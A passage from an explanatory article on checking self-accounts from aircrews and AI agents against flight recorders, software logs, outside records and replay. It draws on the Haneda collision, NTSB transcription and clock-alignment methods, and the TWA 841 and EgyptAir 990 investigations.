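# Checking what operators and AI systems say about an accident against recorders, logs and replay

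## What are self-accounts and recorded traces, and why do investigators want both?

To establish what an operator did, accident investigators use both participants' accounts of what they saw, did and meant and the records machines made at the time. Aviation investigators have used the two together since the late 1950s. Both kinds of evidence now exist for AI systems, which can describe their own conduct and whose operation leaves records.

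A runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport illustrates both kinds of evidence. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard turboprop loaded with earthquake relief supplies was taxiing for takeoff. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the tower controller told its crew at 17:45:14, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5". "Number one" meant first in line for departure, and a holding point is where an aircraft on a taxiway stops short of the runway. The first officer read the instruction back correctly, but the aircraft rolled past the holding point, lined up on the runway and stopped. At 17:47:27 a landing Japan Airlines Airbus A350 struck it. Five of the six coast guard crew died, and the captain survived with serious injuries. All 379 people on the Airbus got out.

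The captain remembered the controller saying "line up and wait", which would have let him onto the runway, and a little later "cleared for takeoff". Neither phrase is on the recordings, which contain no exchange between the controller and his aircraft after the read-back. He gave much the same account by telephone from the airfield, while burned and still waiting for rescue, so the error did not develop over months of retelling.

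The recordings establish what the controller said, but the main evidence for why the captain took it as he did is his own statement. He told investigators that he thought the tower was giving his flight priority because he had mentioned the relief supplies when he filed his flight plan. The controller had looked at the same plan and concluded that the flight needed no priority. The voice recorder gives the captain's account some indirect support. He called for the before-takeoff checklist straight after the instruction, and coast guard crews run that checklist once they have clearance to enter the runway. A captain who knew that he had to stop at C5 would have had little reason to call for it yet. The Japan Transport Safety Board rates it "highly probable" that both pilots mistook the instruction for clearance to enter. That finding is interim, as the investigation was still open in September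 2026, according to Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026).

A self-account is what a person or an AI system says, when asked or in a report, about its own actions and reasons, such as what the captain told investigators. Corroboration is support for an account from evidence that could have come out otherwise and does not derive from the account, such as the checklist call. A recorder is a device that captures measurements or sound as events happen. A log is a time-stamped list that software writes as it works, such as an industrial plant's control-system log of measurements, alarms and commands. A trace is any record left by an AI system's operation, whoever keeps it. A trace kept by someone other than the system or its operator, such as a website that the system visited, is an outside record. The tower's tape had a similar role at Haneda, because neither the crew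 nor the coast guard kept it. It matched the aircraft's own voice recorder on the controller's words.

Replay means running a system again from recorded inputs and settings to see whether the recorded behaviour recurs. Investigators of physical accidents sometimes come close to this. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a case in which a crop-spraying drone hit a road sign and its propeller seriously injured the operator. Investigators recovered the drone's flight records, reproduced the situation to see how its automatic mode behaved, and compared the results with the operator's testimony. They concluded that he had not switched modes properly, so the drone took longer than usual to stop. Investigators cannot rerun a person in the same way. For Haneda, the Board used an A350 simulator to study why the landing crew did not see the stationary aircraft, but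 it could not recreate the pilots' state that evening.

### Flight recorders

Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders are both crash-protected. A data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, control positions and engine settings over time, while a voice recorder stores speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. American regulators made data recorders compulsory in the late 1950s and voice recorders in the 1960s, and gave different reasons for each.

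Regulators needed three attempts to make data recorders mandatory. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) recounts that a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, to require a recording device. Wartime shortages delayed its development, and the Board withdrew the requirement in 1944. The Board issued a similar requirement in 1947 but withdrew it the next year because there was still no suitable recorder to buy.

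The rule that lasted came in August 1957. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) required airliners of more than 12,500 pounds that were certified to fly above 25,000 feet to carry a recorder from July 1958. The recorder stored airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Supporters had told the Board that recorders might have been of some use in about a quarter of the accidents its analysts had studied, and that they would do much to remove "conjecture, supposition, and personal opinion" from the analysis. Opponents thought the benefit was highly exaggerated and estimated that recorders would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years. The Board compromised by exempting lower-flying aircraft, with which the industry had long experience, and requiring recorders on the new high-altitude types, about which civil aviation knew very little.

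Those early recordings held little data. Styli scratched lines on a metal foil that advanced about six inches an hour, so a whole accident could fit into a tenth of an inch, and investigators read the marks through a microscope. Grossi judges that such data could at best establish what happened, without much certainty about why. Later rules required more parameters, reaching 88 for airliners built after August 2002. The most useful addition for checking a pilot's account probably came from a 1997 rule, which followed two fatal Boeing 737 crashes and required airliners to record both the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. If a pilot says which rudder pedal they pressed, investigators can now check the recorded pedal input instead of inferring it from the rudder's movement.

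Even 88 parameters don't show what the pilots had noticed or were trying to do. The FAA made this case for a second device in *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964), arguing that a data recorder supplies information about the airplane, while a voice recorder would supply "firsthand information" about the crew's observation and analysis of their situation. The airlines' trade association objected that a recording could mislead investigators if, for example, a pilot said that the approach lights were not visible, then saw them a moment later and said nothing. The FAA conceded that fragments of speech may mislead in some instances but went ahead because it expected the recordings to help in most. The objection still has some force, since a voice recording is good evidence of what a pilot said at a given second but much weaker evidence of what he saw and didn't mention.

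The rule assigned one channel to each of the two pilots' stations, a third to a microphone that picked up talk in the cockpit, and a fourth to other sources. Turbine-powered airliners had to comply by July 1966, and large pressurised piston aircraft by January 1967. The FAA later moved the July deadline to September. The tape recorders kept the last 30 minutes and recorded over anything older. Solid-state recorders kept two hours, and AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* describes a rule that requires 25 hours on newly built aircraft.

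Investigators also use records made for other purposes. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the tape in its data recorder. The crew's remarks on the voice recorder pointed to a thrust reverser, the part that redirects engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Memory chips in the engine control units, installed to help with maintenance, still held fault messages about that reverser, along with readings of altitude, airspeed and thrust. Many of the records an AI system leaves are similar, because developers keep them for debugging or billing.

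### One run of an AI agent

A language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it. Most AI agents are language models run in a loop. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that operates autonomously to achieve goals, uses tools such as web browsers or programs that execute code, and decides for itself how to accomplish a task.

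Suppose a travel company runs such an agent, and a customer asks it to move a hotel night in Leeds from Thursday to Friday. The customer's message is the user input. The developer or operator places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user input. Here the company might tell the agent to change a booking only if the price does not rise. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness (or scaffolding), combines the system prompt and user input with a description of the available tools and passes them to the model as one input.

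Customers often never see the system prompt, though it can determine what happens to them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, which nobody could have found by reading the users' messages.

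The model now begins to produce text. Many models start with written reasoning, also called chain of thought, before giving an answer or taking an action. In the hotel example, the model might write that Friday's price needs checking first. It then writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the harness recognises as a request to run a program. The model doesn't run anything itself, so the harness sends the request to the hotel's booking site and adds the reply, called the tool output, to the end of the model's input. The model continues from this longer text with another call to change the booking, and the harness adds the site's confirmation. Finally, the model writes a report telling the customer that Friday cost no more than Thursday, so it moved the booking.

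The transcript records all this in order, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool outputs. Logs usually hold other data too, such as the timestamps, model name and text length that Dubois and colleagues mention. The hotel's site keeps its own access log, which is an outside record of the same two requests. The model can receive something different from what a tool returned, because the output passes through the harness. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug unfixed because some of the terminal's error messages never reached it. An investigator who had only the terminal's log would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored those messages.

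The model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, based on the input so far. A small program then picks a word at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next word. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest words. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely word, and raising the temperature gives less likely words more of a chance. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The generator only imitates chance, so the same seed produces the same series of numbers.

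The sampling settings matter to an investigator because one early word can change a whole run. For example, an agent that happens to begin a sentence about changing the booking, rather than one about checking the price, may never look the price up. With the inputs, the settings and the seed, an investigator can attempt a replay, although small differences in the computer's arithmetic may still make the new run differ. To measure how often a behaviour occurs, an investigator can use resampling, which means replaying many times from one recorded point.

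### The account an AI system gives

Suppose the customer complains and someone asks the agent why it moved the booking. The model can only answer by generating a self-account as new text, word by word, from whatever is in its input at that moment. The harness does not look up a stored reason, because the run stored none except any the model had written down.

In the same session, the earlier steps are normally still in the input, and the model can draw on them unless the harness has cut or summarised them to save room. Running a model does not ordinarily change it, so nothing of the hotel run remains in it when a fresh session starts. If the new input contains only the question, the model has nothing else to go on except what it learned in training. It may well still produce a fluent explanation, based on what booking agents generally do rather than on what this one did. Some products offer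 a "memory", which means that the harness saves notes from one session and places them in the input of the next.

An investigator can paste the transcript into the fresh session, and the model can then answer in detail, much as any other reader of the document could. Any agreement between its answer and the transcript corroborates nothing, because the answer derives from the transcript. The Haneda captain, by contrast, got the controller's words wrong but left the cockpit with a belief about priority that was on no tape.

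Self-accounts from AI systems are still useful, partly because transcripts can be very long. In a set of computer-security tests that Dubois and colleagues describe, a single run could take up to 2.5 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model handles. An account can help an investigator find where to look, and it contains claims that may turn out false. The hotel agent's report contains several. The hotel's log can confirm that the booking was moved, and the tool output contains the price the site quoted for Friday. Neither record can establish that the price was the reason for the move, just as the tower's tape could not establish why the captain believed he had priority.

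## How do aviation investigators check a crew's account against the recorders?

Investigators in the United States interview surviving pilots as soon as they can, have other people transcribe the voice recording, and usually let the pilots hear it only after that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American civil aviation accidents, sets out most of this procedure in its staff handbooks. The handbooks are guidance rather than law, and staff can depart from them when a case requires it.

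### Securing the recorders

The most urgent task is to stop the cockpit voice recorder from recording over the audio investigators need. It can keep running while the aircraft has power, so audio of an emergency can be lost after a safe landing, while the aircraft is parked at the gate. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019), the investigator in charge works with the airline to cut the recorder's power as soon as possible, normally by pulling its circuit breaker. Cookson (2025) describes a flight that returned safely to Portland after a plug covering an unused emergency exit failed in the air. Nobody pulled the breaker straight after landing, so the recorder kept running and investigators had no voice recording of the emergency.

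Securing the data recorder is less urgent because it holds at least 25 hours of flight, but investigators control access to it just as strictly. Under the NTSB's *Flight Data Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations*, a company that downloads the data without permission can be removed from the investigation.

NTSB staff do not open or play a voice recorder at the accident site. They secure any phones, cameras or other devices that may have picked up sound in the cockpit. If a recorder comes out of water, they pack it in water to keep it from drying out on the way to the laboratory. Mongolia's accident investigation bureau (AAIB Mongolia, 2026) also forbids its staff to clean, wash or dry a recorder at the site, and can send it to a laboratory in Russia, South Korea or France.

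At the NTSB's laboratory, a specialist copies the entire voice recording, without altering or filtering it, before anyone listens. The specialist and two senior directors (or their deputies) are the first to hear it. They can phone the investigator in charge with urgent information, but they may not play the recording over the phone or email its contents. The investigator in charge may therefore know roughly what the recording contains while colleagues are still interviewing the crew.

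### Interviewing the crew

*Investigation of Human Factors in Accidents and Incidents* (1993), published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, recommends early interviews because memories fade and people begin to rationalise what they did. What they hear from one another and in the news can also contaminate their recollections. If an interview has to wait, investigators should ask for a statement in the meantime.

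Pilots may have good reasons to delay an interview. *Accident Information for Pilots*, written by the Australian pilots' association AIPA, advises them to get medical clearance before any interview and to hold off making a statement until a representative has arrived or given advice. Waiting protects the pilot's own interests, and a pilot in shock may well give a poor account. But it also makes it harder to hold the early interview that ICAO recommends.

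ICAO suggests that the interviewer first let the witness tell the whole story without interruption, which gives "a baseline of uncontaminated information". Specific questions come later because they are more likely to lead the witness. For example, "Was the pilot fatigued?" contains a possible answer, so it is better to ask a colleague to describe the pilot's recent physical condition and mood. Investigators then check what the witnesses said against other evidence, such as work schedules for a claim about fatigue and medical records for one about health.

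The NTSB handbook does not require a crew to give their account before they hear the recording. They usually do, because investigators seek interviews straight away and the crew can listen later, when there is a transcript for them to review. ICAO's reasons for interviewing early would also support this order, since a pilot who has heard the recording can no longer show what he remembered without it. Applying those reasons to recordings is an inference, though, because ICAO's warning about contamination concerns other witnesses and the media.

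ICAO advises investigators to learn as much as possible before an interview, partly so that they don't have to interview the same person twice. But an interviewer who already knows that the recording contains a warning horn may find it hard not to ask about one, and the pilot's answer is then weaker evidence than an unprompted mention.

### Writing the transcript

Typically, an NTSB recorder specialist chairs the group that transcribes the cockpit voice recording, and the members include representatives of the FAA, the aircraft's manufacturer, the pilots' union and the airline. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on the same model. Others know the crew's voices or the airline's procedures. The accident crew and anyone who represents claimants or insurers cannot join.

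According to *Training for Tinkicking and Beyond*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, the union's representative must have known the crew personally. A colleague can more easily tell the crew's voices apart. ICAO also wants people who know the crew to point out anything unusual in how they spoke, as a possible sign of stress or fatigue. But a colleague may prefer an interpretation that favours the crew. Having the manufacturer and the airline in the room probably helps counter this, since their interests often differ from the pilots'.

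The group first plays the whole recording without stopping. It then writes down each word and sound, with its source and time, but no analysis. Members transcribe all the conversation in the part of the recording they have been given, without deciding what is relevant. The 2001 edition of the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* estimated that a 30-minute recording typically took a group until late on the second day, and members could not leave the group until they had finished.

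Under the NTSB's rules, the group writing the transcript may link a noise to a specific action only if the noise is distinctive enough for a listener to identify it out of context. Even then, the group writes "sound similar to" the movement of a lever. If a pilot has told investigators that he moved the flap lever at a certain point, and the recording has a click there, the group may not use his account to identify the click. Otherwise the account could shape the transcript, and the transcript would then appear to confirm the account.

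Speech can present the same problem, because people tend to hear what they expect. *The Process*, from erebus.co.nz, a website about the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand airliner in Antarctica, argues that transcribers should treat a passage as unintelligible if they disagree significantly about it. The NTSB aims for consensus but allows the transcript to include differing versions, and two of its directors decide whether these stay in the final text. Publishing both versions keeps more information, but a reader may then choose whichever one suits the pilot's account. The stricter rule prevents this but discards words that one listener may have heard correctly.

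Once the transcript exists, surviving crew members can read it and listen to the recording under supervision. The NTSB calls this a courtesy. Each pilot can choose to listen alone or with the others. Nobody may change the transcript afterwards, but the accompanying factual report may include the crew's comments. Under the 2001 edition, such comments routinely went into that report, but the 2019 edition only permits them.

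The crew's comments can be valuable, because a pilot may recognise a noise that the group could not identify or know what a half-finished sentence referred to. But they are weak corroboration, because a pilot who has read the transcript may simply be following it, and two pilots who listened together may have influenced each other.

### Putting the recordings on one clock

To compare what a pilot said with what the aircraft did, investigators need to match the voice recording to the flight data second by second. Joseph Gregor, an NTSB engineer, explained in the agency's *Journal of Accident Investigation* (2006) that the two recorders generally ran on separate clocks and stored no time of day, so an analyst knew only how long after the start of each recording something had happened.

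Analysts can use radio calls to align the voice recording with the flight data. When a pilot presses the microphone switch to call a controller, the voice recorder captures the speech and often a brief electrical noise from the switch. The data recorder checks the switch once a second and stores a 1 if it is on and a 0 if it is off. The analyst converts the voice recording into a similar row of ones and zeros, then matches the two rows by the lengths of the calls and the gaps between them, because these form a distinctive pattern even though individual calls look alike.

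Gregor's method, called cross-correlation, slides one row along the other and measures how well they match at each position:

Z(n) = Σₖ FDR(k) · CVR(k + n)

FDR(k) is the state of the switch at second k of the flight data, and CVR(k + n) is its state at second k + n of the voice recording. The sum runs over every k. The product is 1 only when both rows contain a 1, so Z(n) is the number of seconds in which the switch is on in both recordings if the offset between them is n. The best estimate of the offset is the n that makes Z(n) largest.

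Suppose the data recorder has the switch on at seconds 2, 5, 6 and 9, and the voice recorder has it on at seconds 1, 2, 5 and 7. With no offset, seconds 2 and 5 match, so Z(0) = 2. If n = −1, seconds 2 and 6 of the flight data match seconds 1 and 5 of the voice recording, so again Z = 2. If n = −4, seconds 5, 6 and 9 match seconds 1, 2 and 5, which gives Z = 3. No other offset does as well. The voice recording therefore starts four seconds into the flight data:

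| Second of flight data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recorder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice recorder, aligned | | | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The call at second 2 came before the surviving voice recording begins. The one at second 11 is missing from the flight data, which can happen when a pilot holds the switch for less than a second and releases it before the next check. Gregor found such mismatches in real data too. They make the peak in Z(n) lower and broader but do not move it unless there are a great many. In a real case with far longer recordings, the method produced a clear peak at an offset of 1,763 seconds.

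A controller's tape of one of these radio calls can then supply the time of day, if the tape has a reliable clock.

A single offset is enough only if both recorders run at the same rate. Otherwise the analyst fits a line to the matched calls, t(CVR) = b · t(FDR) + C, where C is the offset and b is the ratio of the two recorders' rates. With two solid-state recorders that are working properly, b should be almost exactly 1, and in one of Gregor's examples it was 1.0001. A tape recorder's speed can vary during a flight, and the analyst then has to fit a curve instead.

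Gregor developed the method for a case in which the usual approach had failed. In May 2002, smoke entered the cockpit of a Dornier 328 on its way to New York. Engineers tried to align its recordings by hand, assuming that brief power cuts had interrupted one of the recorders, but they needed so many breaks that they began to doubt the procedure. Cross-correlation gave a usable match, and the fitted line had b = 0.9831. The manufacturer then traced the mismatch to the aircraft, which was sending its data recorder 61 groups of readings a minute instead of 60, so each group covered about 0.984 seconds. Counting each group as a full second would have produced an error of about ten seconds after ten minutes, enough to place a pilot's warning after the event he was warning about.

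Even for a good alignment, Gregor allows an error of up to a second either way, because the data recorder checks the microphone switch only once a second. If a pilot says he called for flaps before his colleague moved the lever, and the two events are half a second apart in the aligned recordings, the recordings may not be enough to establish which came first.

### What flight data do not show directly

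A flight data recorder stores separate readings, which a plot joins into a continuous line. Depending on the parameter, it may take several readings a second, one a second, or fewer. Suppose it reads the position of a rudder pedal twice a second, including at 10.0 and 10.5 seconds. If a pilot pushes the pedal at 10.1 seconds and releases it by 10.4, both readings are zero and the plotted line between them is flat.

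The flat line is consistent with a pilot's statement that he tapped the pedal. At this rate, a 0.3-second push that begins at a random moment has a 40% chance of falling between readings. A push longer than half a second must coincide with at least one reading, so if the pilot says he held the pedal down for two seconds, the flat line contradicts him, provided the readings are sound. An investigator therefore has to know the sampling interval before treating a missing movement as evidence. For a short push, measurements that the recorder reads more often, such as sideways acceleration, may help.

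Investigators can also misread the order of events within a second. Gregor explains that the recorder takes readings in a fixed sequence and stores them in groups that normally cover one second each. Two values in the same row of a table can therefore be most of a second apart. If the recorder reads the pedal near the start of each second and the rudder near the end, the rudder may appear to move before the pedal. An analyst can correct for this using each parameter's place in the sequence.

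Some aircraft systems filter a measurement before it reaches the recorder, smoothing out rapid changes to remove electrical noise. This also smooths real movements. For example, if a simple filter averages the previous second of data and the rudder swings 10 degrees for 0.3 seconds and returns, the filtered value never exceeds 3 degrees and takes 1.3 seconds to rise and fall back to zero. A pilot who remembers a brief, sharp movement could therefore be right even though the recording shows a small, gentle one. Recording the filtered value more often would not help, because the filter has already removed the detail.

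Sensors also take time to respond. If an altitude measurement lags by half a second while an aircraft descends at 6,000 feet a minute, the recorded altitude is 50 feet too high. An error of that size could matter in a dispute about how high the aircraft was when the pilot began to pull up, though it hardly matters in cruise.

Other recorded parameters are calculated. For example, a computer normally works out airspeed from air pressure, so a blocked pressure tube can lead to a precise but false speed in the recording. Similarly, a recorded command to a control surface is not a measurement of the surface's position. A pilot's account of what he saw is harder to check because the value on his display may have come from a different sensor or computer than the one that supplied the recorder.

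Investigators must convert the recorder's raw numbers into units such as feet or degrees. The NTSB asks the airline or manufacturer where each parameter is located in the data, what its range is and what formula converts it. A wrong formula can make an ordinary control movement look extreme. The NTSB's flight data handbook requires a warning on preliminary data that may include unchecked values. The final report contains checked values for the parameters and periods that investigators consider relevant, but not necessarily for everything the recorder stored.

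Investigators can sometimes use the cockpit voice recording to check the flight data. In a sound spectrum study, a specialist analyses the frequencies in the audio, which in ideal conditions can reveal engine speed or how fast the aircraft was moving along the ground. This check is useful because the microphone is separate from the sensors that feed the data recorder.

### How much weight eyewitnesses get

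Despite these gaps, investigators tend to trust recordings far more than witnesses on the ground. English and Kuzel (2014), in *Reliability of Eyewitness Reports to a Major Aviation Accident*, tested whether this distrust of witnesses was justified. They analysed an archive of more than 300 witness statements about the crash of a wide-body airliner in clear daylight. More than 200 of the witnesses were within an area of three or four square kilometres and answered a question with two possible answers.

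Even so, the answers were sometimes too divided to support a statistically significant conclusion about a basic, large-scale event. (If 200 people split 105 to 95, for example, chance could easily produce that majority.) Witnesses who gave opposite answers had stood in much the same places, and no distance or direction of view was clearly best, so the researchers could not identify a better-placed group to believe. English and Kuzel, whose study appeared in a journal of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, concluded that investigators were right to place little value on eyewitness accounts of crashes.

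The result applies only loosely to flight crews, because a person on the ground may have glimpsed an unfamiliar event for a few seconds, while a pilot took part in it and knows what he was trying to do. The study is better evidence against judging an account by how many witnesses support it, since adding more statements does not remove an error that many people make.

Bauer (2024), in *Potential and Capability of Eyewitness Data*, argues for taking eyewitnesses more seriously. His company sells a method in which witnesses return to where they stood and mark an aircraft's path on photographs of the view. After an Austrian police helicopter crashed into Lake Achensee in 2011, investigators used the method to reconstruct its route within days. The wreck was still in the lake, so they could not have used its flight data. Bauer reports that the recorder's data confirmed the route after it was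 recovered. The last nine seconds of data were incomplete, and investigators used the witness data to fill them in.

One of the Achensee witnesses nevertheless reported that the helicopter crossed from his left, when the flight data showed it coming from his right. Bauer has a commercial interest in the method, and one successful case does not establish how often it works, but it suggests that what investigators ask may matter as much as whom they ask. Marking a position against a familiar skyline is easier than describing the flight path from memory, and an investigator can compare several witnesses' marks geometrically.

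### Using recorders to explain what a crew did

The reason for an action is the hardest part of a crew's account to check. In *The Role of Aircraft Recorders in Human Performance Investigations*, Walhout (1983) wrote that about 60% of accidents were attributed to limited or degraded pilot performance. He argued that explanations of such errors had been largely speculative until large transport aircraft carried both kinds of recorder. He then used recorder data from two accidents to explain why events unfolded as they did, looking at the crew's behaviour, the operation and the surroundings.

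The accident reports in Walhout's references concern the crashes of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in 1972 and an American Airlines Boeing 727 at St. Thomas in the Virgin Islands in 1976. The Miami crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light while their aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. Flight data can establish such a descent, and the cockpit conversation makes it much easier to see why three experienced airmen let it continue.

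Walhout concluded that recorders were essential to this kind of work. Two accidents are enough to show that recordings can support an explanation of crew behaviour, but not how often such explanations are correct. An investigator who knows the aircraft crashed can easily find a remark that seems to explain the crash.

ICAO's guidance offers some protection against this, using a method from Australia's air safety investigators. They first ask whether a condition such as fatigue or a visual illusion probably existed, then ask separately whether it probably influenced what happened. ICAO's example is an airliner that runs off the end of a runway at "Anytown" after a night landing. Investigators begin with 17 possible human factors and select nine for detailed study. One is the "black hole" illusion, in which a pilot approaching over dark ground has too few visual cues to judge the approach correctly.

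Research had already established the characteristic path that pilots fly under this illusion. The path in the Anytown flight data closely matches it, and the voice recording indicates that the crew thought their approach was accurate. Late in the approach, they noticed that they were too low, picked up too much speed while correcting, and overran the runway. No sensor recorded the illusion, but the two recordings corroborate the explanation because the flight path could have had a different shape and the crew could have voiced doubts earlier. The investigators conclude that the illusion "probably" contributed to the captain's misjudgement. ICAO accepts that others can challenge such a conclusion, depending on the weight of the evidence behind it.

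## What happens when a crew and the recorders disagree, or the recording is missing?

When a pilot's account contradicts the flight data, either the pilot or the investigators who interpreted the data may be wrong. Three cases show how hard it can be to tell which. In 1979 the crew of TWA flight 841 survived and denied an action that investigators attributed to them. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed in 1999, American and Egyptian authorities drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings. The 2025 crash of Air India flight 171 still had no official cause in early December 2026.

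### TWA flight 841

On the night of 4 April 1979, a Boeing 727 with 89 people on board was cruising in smooth air at 39,000 feet over Michigan when it rolled to the right and went into a spiral dive. It dropped to about 5,000 feet in 63 seconds. The crew regained control and landed in Detroit. Eight passengers were slightly hurt.

The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-31, N840TW, Near Saginaw, Michigan* (1981) describes what the captain, Harvey Gibson, remembered. He was sorting charts from his flight bag when he felt a buzzing, which became a light shaking within two or three seconds. The autopilot was turning the control wheel to the left, but the aircraft was banking to the right. Gibson disconnected the autopilot, turned the wheel almost fully left and pushed the left rudder pedal, but the aircraft rolled over completely and began a second roll. He closed the throttles, extended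 the speed brakes and, at around 15,000 feet, called for the landing gear. The crew heard a sound like an explosion, and the aircraft began to respond.

The aircraft had lost the No. 7 slat from its right wing. Slats are panels along the front edge of a wing that extend for extra lift during takeoff and landing. The 727's pilots normally extend them with the lever that also works the flaps at the back of the wing, and TWA's handbook set a limit of 25,000 feet for their use. If a single slat stays out in fast cruise, that wing loses lift and the aircraft rolls towards it. Investigators accepted that this had started the trouble, but could not learn from the crew why the slat was out. The pilots denied moving any control that would have extended it and remembered no warning lights beforehand.

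Investigators could not settle the matter directly from the data recorder. It was an early foil recorder that tracked only four parameters, which did not include the flap lever or the slats, so investigators had to rely on elimination and comparison.

Investigators first asked whether the slat could have come out by itself. Hydraulic pressure and a mechanical lock both hold a retracted slat in place, so both would have had to fail, and the failures would have lit warning lights. Even then, something would have had to pull the slat out. In cruise, the air was pressing it in with a force of about 700 pounds, which would have fallen to zero only if the vertical acceleration had dropped from 1 g to about 0.35 g. The recording contains no such drop. Investigators also considered a fracture of the piston that moves the slat, but no 727 had suffered one in more than 36 million flight hours. The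 argument is weaker because nobody ever found the piston, the locking parts or most of the cylinder.

For comparison, Boeing flew another 727 in similar conditions in October 1980 and extended the four slats that come out together at the first flap setting. The test aircraft lost half a knot of airspeed per second. The accident aircraft had slowed at the same rate, from 245 to 240 knots in the ten seconds after the shaking began. The NTSB reasoned that the drag must have been similar too, so the same four slats had probably been out. A fault might extend one slat, but four extended slats suggested that somebody had moved the lever.

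Investigators also magnified the foils 200 times and found that both aircraft had shaken about six times a second. This is weaker evidence than the speed loss, because six times a second was also about the fastest vibration either recorder could register. Otherwise the two plots did not look much alike, which investigators attributed to the test aircraft's different autopilot and a maintenance switch left in the wrong position.

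They also ran 118 trials in a Boeing simulator. With the No. 7 slat out, the simulated aircraft rolled right while the autopilot turned the wheel left, as Gibson had described. But pilots who acted promptly could level the wings and keep them level with the wheel turned about 46 of a possible 80 degrees. A pilot could wait 16 seconds and still recover, losing about 6,000 feet. A delay of 17 seconds or more led to a dive much like the recorded one.

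This seemed to contradict Gibson's statement that the controls had not worked. But the simulator left out some effects of sideslip, in which an aircraft moves partly sideways through the air. The NTSB later calculated that full rudder could have produced enough sideslip to make the aircraft uncontrollable much earlier, which brings its explanation closer to his. The two accounts still differ about the start of the dive. Gibson remembered one continuous roll. The recorded heading, however, jumped five degrees in half a second, too fast for a real turn at 1 g, and tests showed that a rapid roll to the left could cause such an error in the heading gyroscope. Investigators inferred that he had brought the wings almost level once, then become distracted and lost control during a second roll.

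The voice recorder might have helped, but 21 minutes of its 30-minute tape were blank, and the rest held only conversation on the ground in Detroit. A cockpit button could erase the tape, but only on the ground with the parking brake set. Gibson said he usually erased the tape after a flight to prevent misuse of private conversations, but could not recall doing so this time. The other two pilots said they had not pressed the button or seen him press it. Tests found no fault in the recorder. The aircraft landed about 43 minutes after the dive began, so the recorder would have taped over the dive anyway, but the tape could have held at least 25 minutes of the crew's conversation before landing.

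The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably tried to extend the flaps slightly without the slats, perhaps to improve the aircraft's performance. When the slats came out too, the crew retracted them, but the No. 7 slat was already out of alignment and stuck. The agency said it could not establish conclusively why the crew would have extended the slats.

Gibson never accepted this, and the aviation journalist David Learmount describes Gibson's long campaign to have the evidence re-examined. According to Wikipedia's *TWA Flight 841 (1979)*, the pilots' union argues instead that a faulty yaw damper drove the lower of the 727's two rudders to its limit. A yaw damper moves the rudder automatically to stop an aircraft swinging from side to side. Investigators had fed false signals to the yaw damper in the simulator, but the pilots flying it overcame them easily, and the resulting traces did not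 match the accident. The dispute has outlasted the investigation by decades, with Air Facts Journal publishing *The NTSB Got It Wrong on TWA Flight 841* in 2025.

### EgyptAir flight 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had jurisdiction but asked the NTSB to run the investigation.

The flight was long enough to need two crews. Normally the first crew would have flown for three or four hours, but the relief first officer asked to take over about 20 minutes after takeoff, saying that he was not going to sleep. A few minutes after the aircraft reached cruising altitude, the captain left for the toilet and the relief first officer was alone at the controls. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP* (2002) combines the two recordings into one sequence:

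| Time | Controls and aircraft | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| 01:48:30 | Level flight at 33,000 feet | Unintelligible comment |
| 01:48:40 | | Relief first officer, quietly: "I rely on God" |
| 01:49:45 | Autopilot disconnects | |
| 01:49:48 | | "I rely on God" again |
| 01:49:53–54 | Throttles move to idle, elevators move nose-down | |
| 01:49:57–01:50:05 | Aircraft dives | "I rely on God", seven more times |
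| 01:50:06–08 | Elevators move further nose-down | Captain returns: "What's happening?" Relief first officer repeats the phrase twice more |
| 01:50:15 | Both elevators start to move nose-up | Captain asks again |
| 01:50:21–23 | Elevators split, fuel levers move to cutoff | |
| 01:50:24–30 | Throttles move to full, speed brakes extend | Captain asks about the engines |
| 01:50:31–37 | Elevators stay split | Captain, repeatedly: "Pull with me" |

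The American case rests mainly on the controls. An autopilot that disconnects because of a fault sets off a warning, and the voice recorder picked up none, so somebody had probably disconnected it by hand. The throttles moved back at 25 degrees a second, faster than the automatic throttle's maximum of 10.5, and ended up lower than it would have set them in those conditions. The elevators, the tail panels that pitch the nose up or down, then moved nose-down. On a 767, the captain's control column connects to the left elevator and the first officer's to the right. If the captain pulled while the first officer pushed, the left elevator would go nose-up and the right one nose-down, which matches the data. The fuel levers also have to be lifted out of a notch, so a pilot is unlikely to move both by accident.

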